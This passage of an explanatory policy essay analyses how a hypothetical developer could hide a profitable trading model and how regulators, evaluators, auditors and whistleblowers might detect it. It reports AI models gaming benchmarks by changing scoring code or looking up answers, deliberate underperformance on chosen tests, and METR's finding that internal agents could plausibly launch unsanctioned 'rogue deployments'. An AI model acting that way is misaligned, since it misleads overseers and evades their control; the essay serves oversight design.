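These rules depend on how important the money is to investors, so they work worst for the largest developers. Trading income of $2 billion would be only 4% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion, and a company of that size might report it within a broader category of income. If Corvane's founder personally owned the trading affiliate, its profits might not appear in Corvane's accounts, although Corvane would normally have to disclose any large dealings with the affiliate.

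The Supreme Court limited shareholders' ability to sue over silence in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored liquids, including high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a rule that would sharply restrict such fuel from 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports. In 2018 the company announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for the oil was shrinking, and its shares fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie committed fraud by not disclosing a known trend.

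The Court unanimously held that pure silence does not violate the part of the antifraud rule that Moab relied on, even when another rule requires disclosure. That part covers false statements and half-truths, which are true statements that mislead because they leave out something important. In the Court's example, a child who has eaten a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. Saying nothing would be pure silence.

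If Corvane's annual report omitted the trading model, shareholders could not sue under this provision for the omission alone. But if the report attributed the company's growth to "strong demand for our assistant" when most of it came from trading, that would be a half-truth. The claim would belong to shareholders who sold too cheaply because they did not know about the trading profits.

Corvane would still have reasons to obey the reporting rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company for leaving out required information, whether or not the omission misleads anyone. The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because investors can then sue if the registration document omits an important fact that the rules required. A developer preparing for a listing therefore faces more pressure to reveal a secret source of income than one that listed years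 ago.

As long as Corvane stayed private, it would not have to publish these reports. It could not lie to investors when selling them shares, but it could tell them about the trading under a confidentiality agreement.

### What market regulators would see

The CFTC, the American futures regulator, would see the trades even if Corvane told it nothing. When an account holds more than a set number of futures contracts, its broker must report the position to the CFTC every day, and the agency can ask who owns and controls the account. A business that earns $2 billion a year would almost certainly exceed that threshold, so officials could link Corvane Capital to its parent and estimate its profits from changes in its positions.

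Regulators would know much less about how Corvane Capital chose its trades than about the trades themselves. A company that trades futures only with its own money does not generally have to register with the CFTC. Large exchanges require traders to mark orders as manual or automated, but the "automated" label doesn't distinguish a language model from a simple program. If Corvane traded directly on a European exchange as an investment firm, MiFID II would require it to notify the authorities that it used algorithms, but not to submit the model for safety testing.

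The CFTC would examine this information for manipulation, excessive positions and threats to the market. If it found none, it would have little reason to investigate the model. The agency must keep traders' positions confidential, but it can share them with other federal and state agencies that ask. California's Office of Emergency Services could ask for them, but it would first need a reason to suspect that an AI developer was trading futures.

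## Testing a developer who gains from silence

The CFTC could see Corvane's trades and an AI evaluator could test its assistant, but neither would learn that an unreleased model was choosing the trades. Testing the assistant more thoroughly would not reveal that model. Evaluators need ways to find out what other models a developer has, and a developer that profits from keeping a model secret needs a reason to disclose it.

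### What a low score proves

A low score shows only that the evaluator did not elicit an ability. The model may still have it. According to Barnett and Thiergart, people make three assumptions when they conclude from low scores that a model is harmless: that the evaluator has thought of every important way the model could do harm, that a model which fails the practice tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the elicitation was good enough.

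All three assumptions could be wrong at Corvane. An evaluator who tests for hacking and bioweapons design has not thought of trading. An evaluator who did think of it might quiz the model on next month's economic news, but the model could do badly and still predict the price of wheat over the next minute. Without Corvane's price feeds, the evaluator also would not see the model at its best.

Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might justify the assumption about elicitation when the danger is misuse by customers. To do so, evaluators may need more access than customers get, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. This access can let an evaluator elicit more from the model than a customer could, but not more than Corvane could, since Corvane has the same model, its own data and as much time as it wants.

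A developer can also make a model underperform on chosen subjects while it performs normally on everything else. Running more tests does not solve this problem. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding assistant that is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that would write insecure code 1% of the time if untrustworthy. After 1,000 clean tests, the odds that it is untrustworthy are below 1 in 20,000, but this assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and temporarily lowered emissions, so even 1,000 of those tests would all have come back clean.

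### Testing the strongest internal model

Evaluators can ask for the strongest model a developer uses internally, whether or not the company plans to release it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial of this approach. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to happen periodically instead of before launches, so that it could include models with no release date. METR ran a second round between August and October.

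In the first round, METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security measures. It could not have reached this assessment by testing released models alone, because the assessment depended on the companies' internal models and how the companies monitored them.

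The pilot would have been much less useful for testing a company with something to hide. Any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, to preserve its relationships with the companies. It warned that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". However, the companies could not veto publication, which was an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had to approve the report.

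A developer also has to decide which of its models is the strongest. Corvane's trading model might be worse at programming than another internal model, and Corvane could honestly submit that other model as its strongest, leaving the trading model untested. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness". Developers keep many checkpoints, research models and customised versions, and an accurate finding about one of them can mislead readers about the company. A complete list of the models in use, with the purpose of each, would reduce this risk, especially if the evaluator chose which ones to test. The list would take the developer little effort, but the evaluator would still need a way to discover any model missing from it.

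### Signed declarations

Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. If the experts found the justifications inadequate, the developer would have to stop development. The burden of proof would therefore fall on the developer, which knows far more about its models than the evaluator does.

Under such a rule, Corvane would have to explain why its tests covered every important threat. A regulator could also require a more direct declaration, signed by a senior executive, that the company had listed every model it uses to make money. Declarations take little effort to make, and a company that left out a model would be making a false statement that a court can punish. They also help catch honest mistakes, because a developer that has to list its models may notice one that nobody has tested.

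A developer can word a declaration so that it is true but still hides an ability. Corvane could truthfully state that it knew of no undisclosed *dangerous* ability if it considered trading harmless. Outsiders need to read the exact wording to notice such a gap, which they cannot always do. Lucas Sato of METR said that the public report on GPT-5 left out details and specific language from OpenAI's assurance checklist, but that no omission affected METR's conclusions.

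Outside experts can find weak reasoning in what a developer submits. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work, reading unredacted drafts and obtaining more evidence from the company. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought some of the report's conclusions might be overconfident. In a later review, METR (2026) disagreed more strongly, finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence.

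These disagreements are good evidence that a reviewer can be independent while relying on a company for access. But Anthropic chose to show METR its arguments, and a review of submitted arguments cannot reveal a model the company leaves out.

The proposal to stop development is harder to carry out. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, particularly for AI systems that act on their own, so a strict rule might halt most advanced AI development. A government unwilling to do that could still require the declarations and punish false ones.

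### Outside auditors

An auditor can check a developer's statements against its records and interview its staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of audit and gives rough estimates of their cost.

| Level of assurance | Length | Estimated cost | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Any intentional concealment |
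| Moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Careless practices and selective reporting of results | Hidden systems and undisclosed training |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that relies on tampered monitoring or collusion |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

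The two lower levels are unlikely to catch a company that deceives its auditor. In January 2026, the researchers considered the two higher levels infeasible, but thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 and very high assurance by late 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily. The six companies that signed the White House accord must therefore hire auditors before anyone has shown that an audit can reliably detect concealment. Stan also reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

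A moderate audit might still uncover Corvane's trading by accident, because the auditor would interview staff in several departments and see samples of records on how the company allocates its computing power. But the proposed audits focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. An auditor with those instructions might hear about the trading model and reasonably leave it out of the report. To prevent that, the audit contract would have to include a question about what internal models are for.

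*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI auditors do as financial auditors do and draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without justification. This would bring back some of the pressure to disclose that Corvane avoids with its customers, because an auditor who asks for the trading account and doesn't get it knows that something is missing.

An auditor who depends on the company's fees may be reluctant to draw such a conclusion. The researchers cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop major frauds, as warnings about relying on a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client that pays more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. A specialist in advanced AI would struggle to stay below that limit because there are few developers. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors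 itself.

### Following the computers and the money

Compute accounting means tracking how a company uses its computing power and comparing this with what it has declared. Suppose Corvane has 100,000 AI chips and declares that it uses 60,000 to train new models, 35,000 to serve customers and 5,000 for other research. If its logs show that it used 20,000 of the training chips all spring on a model it never declared, the auditor has good reason to ask about that model.

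This method is better at finding a large training run than a model in use. Once Corvane has trained its trading model, it might need only 500 chips to run it, or 0.5% of its total. An auditor who can account for the company's computing only to within 2% would not notice. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that compute accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors doing less thorough audits will probably have to trust the company's own figures.

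Corvane's income would be easier to check. The auditor can multiply the number of subscribers by the price they pay, which gives about $3 billion. If the accounts of Corvane and its affiliate show $5 billion, the companies have to explain the other $2 billion. Because financial auditors already check revenue, an AI auditor could often make this comparison in a few days. An honest company with unusual income, such as a large gain on an investment, could easily explain it.

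The comparison would reveal Corvane's trading business but not whether a model was behind it. Corvane could say that human traders had earned the money, so the auditor would still need to see trading logs and talk to the traders. The method also requires access to affiliates' accounts, and it could miss a trading firm that Corvane's founder owned personally. It works poorly for detecting hidden persuasion abilities, because extra revenue from a more persuasive assistant would look like ordinary subscription income. Despite these gaps, income is probably the best place to start looking for a capability that a developer hides for profit.

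### Employees who report

Employees can tell an auditor where to look. Suppose that 20 people know about Corvane's trading model, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it before the secret loses its value. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. If only five people know, the chance is about 10%. Corvane therefore has a reason to keep the group small, though it will probably need to include accountants and lawyers as well as researchers.

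Legal protection makes reporting less risky, but an employee who reports may still give up a lot of money. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. If an AI law paid the same share, the reward from a $1 million fine would be at most $300,000, which would probably not tempt a researcher who earned $2 million a year from the trading profits. A $1.5 billion fine could bring a reward of $150 million to $450 million, which might tempt nearly everyone in the group.

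A reward also requires a violation, and secret trading does not violate California's law. A signed declaration would solve this, because the researcher could show an official that the company had lied. Declarations and rewards therefore work better together.

Large rewards can encourage false accusations and make colleagues distrust each other. Paying only after a successful case discourages baseless reports, but an innocent company would still face an investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports protected channels for staff, and its highest level of audit includes rewards for reports of theft or unexplained computing. Audits at that level are infeasible today because they require new monitoring technology, but rewards could be useful much sooner because they work without it.

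### Why random tests do not catch a company that wants to fail

Evaluators often keep their questions secret so that developers cannot train models to answer them. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues developed a theory of when this secrecy leads developers to build broadly capable models. In their theory, an evaluator represents society but knows about only some of the abilities that matter. The developer wants the highest possible score and may know about abilities that the evaluator does not.

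Suppose eight skills matter equally, the developer has 100 units of effort, and its score on each skill is the square root of the effort it spends there. If the evaluator publishes a test of four skills, the developer spends 25 units on each. It scores 5 on those four and 0 on the rest, an average of 2.5. If the developer thinks a secret test is equally likely to cover any of the eight, it spends 12.5 units on each and scores about 3.5 on all of them. The secret test can have this effect even if the evaluator knows only four of the skills, as long as the developer doesn't know which four.

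Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published test can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator does not know every relevant task. If the evaluator instead draws one task at random, the loss is at most

4B × D

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to the score on any task. D measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from what matters to society. If D is zero, the developer builds the best model for society. The loss can never exceed B, so the formula guarantees nothing once D passes one quarter.

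A test with one task is also very noisy. If scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, a random sample of 16 tasks reduces the variation to about 5 points. But each round shows the developer more of what the evaluator knows. If there are N possible tasks and the evaluator reveals k in each round, the limit on the loss after t rounds is 4B × kt/(kt + N), provided the developer's initial expectations were right. With 400 possible tasks, this guarantee becomes worthless after nine rounds of 16 tasks or 134 rounds of one task.

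The evaluator can recover by adding tasks in areas it has neglected, perhaps after users complain about failures there. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions for language models. Their evaluator initially knew of only four of the eight underlying skills. The loss kept growing if the evaluator never added the missing areas, but rose at first and then shrank if it did.

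The result depends on the developer wanting a high score. Keeping exam questions secret makes a student study everything only if the student wants to pass. Corvane wants a low score on trading and would get one by submitting its ordinary assistant, whichever trading questions the evaluator drew.

Random tests might help a little if Corvane sold the same model it used for trading. To hide the ability, it would have to weaken the model on a wide range of financial questions, including some that paying customers cared about. If Corvane only used the model internally, weakening it for tests would not affect any customers. Secret tests also make it harder for the public to check the evaluator's work, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge.

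### What a fine has to outweigh

A developer that cares only about money will hide an ability when the secret's value, V, exceeds the expected fine. If p is the chance of detection and F is the fine, hiding pays when

V > p × F

By the earlier formula, a secret that earns $2 billion a year and lasts three months on average is worth about $0.49 billion. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.2% of that, so it would not deter a developer from keeping the secret even if detection were certain.

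The European maximum of 3% of turnover could deter a very large developer, if the law covered the model. A company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a fine of $1.5 billion, and hiding would stop being profitable once the chance of detection rose above about 33%. If 20 employees each had a 2% chance of reporting, the chance of detection would just reach that level. But Corvane's turnover is a tenth of that company's, so its maximum fine would be $150 million, which is less than the secret is worth. Fines based on turnover are therefore weakest against a small company with a very profitable secret.

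The same fine can be much more effective if developers can report confidentially. Corvane might lose the whole value of its secret by obeying a law that required public disclosure, but if it could report only to a regulator, it would lose only what the risk of a leak cost it. In the earlier example, that risk cost about $12 million for the three-month secret and $3.3 billion for the one that would have lasted ten years.

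| What the developer loses by obeying | $1 million fine | $150 million fine | $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $490 million: a three-month secret becomes public | Never deters | Never deters | Deters above 33% detection |
| $12 million: a confidential report of that secret | Never deters | Deters above 8% | Deters above 0.8% |
| $10 billion: a ten-year secret becomes public | Never deters | Never deters | Never deters |
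| $3.3 billion: a confidential report of that secret | Never deters | Never deters | Never deters |

With a confidential channel, a $150 million fine could be enough to make Corvane report a three-month secret. A regulator that cannot raise fines or improve detection may still be able to lower the cost of obeying, for instance by storing reports more securely. More secure storage would not help if the developer feared the regulator more than it feared its rivals.

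No fine in the table deters a developer from keeping a ten-year secret. American futures law is a better model because it lets the CFTC seek penalties of up to three times a violator's gain. A fine of that size would deter concealment whenever the chance of detection was above one third, however valuable the secret. The fine would also grow the longer the developer hid the capability. But a developer that had already spent its trading profits on computers might not be able to pay.

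These calculations ignore lawsuits, lost customers and the risk of prison for executives, all of which strengthen deterrence. They also assume that publicity destroys the whole value of a secret, although Renaissance kept making money after the public knew it had an edge. But regulators often impose much less than the maximum fine.

### Leaks, costs and discouraged testing

Developers can reasonably worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. Trading firms had the same worry when the CFTC wanted their source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends precautions such as having evaluators work on the company's premises and use monitored computers. Companies considering a merger already use "clean teams", who can read confidential files but take no part in decisions where that information could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have helped test software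 that protects both sides' information while an evaluator examines a model. The tests so far have covered only small systems that were not in commercial use.

These precautions protect a model's weights better than they protect the knowledge that the model can trade profitably, which an auditor could reveal in one sentence. An auditor who works for several AI companies might also use one client's findings when advising another. The evaluator should therefore ask about methods only if a model's declared uses and earnings do not make sense.

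Audits also impose costs on companies that have nothing to hide. A $1 million audit would cost Corvane 0.02% of its revenue, but it would cost a start-up with $5 million in revenue 20%. If the requirement applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as California's heaviest duties do, the fee would be at most 0.2% of revenue. Staff time would add to the cost, and the researchers who estimated the fees describe their estimates as very uncertain. Even if the cost were several times higher, large developers could easily afford it.

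A more serious objection is that developers who must report every test result might test less. Corvane, for example, could rely on its trading account instead. A rule that required companies to report uses and income would avoid this problem, because Corvane cannot collect its profits without creating records of both. The rule would work less well for an ability that a developer had not yet used, such as finding software flaws that it might sell later. Regulators would have to require tests for such abilities, so that developers could not avoid reporting them by not testing.

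### When models score too high

Evaluators might reasonably object that test scores are more often too high than too low. In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed evidence that models inflate their scores by cheating. METR had found models changing the scoring code or looking for existing answers. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found that some looked up benchmark answers online. When it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models versions of common tests that they could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

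People also inflate scores. Kovařík and colleagues note that some smartphones contain software that boosts their performance during common speed tests. Most AI companies gain more from looking capable than from looking weak.

Overstatement is very probably more common than understatement in the tests that companies publish. This does not tell us how common concealment is, because evaluators can catch a model cheating by reading its work but cannot read the work of a model they have never seen. A developer may delay a useful product if an evaluator overestimates its model's hacking ability, but people may not fix their software in time if the evaluator underestimates it.

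An evaluator who expects only inflated scores could make concealment easier by dismissing a surprisingly good result as cheating. A better response would be to read the transcript, repeat the task without the suspected loophole, and ask the developer whether any internal model does better. There is no public evidence that an AI developer has hidden a money-making ability in the way Corvane does, so regulators would struggle to justify continuous audits of every company for this reason alone. They could more easily justify asking large developers to list their internal models and explain their sources of income, and reserving longer investigations for companies whose answers are inconsistent or implausible.
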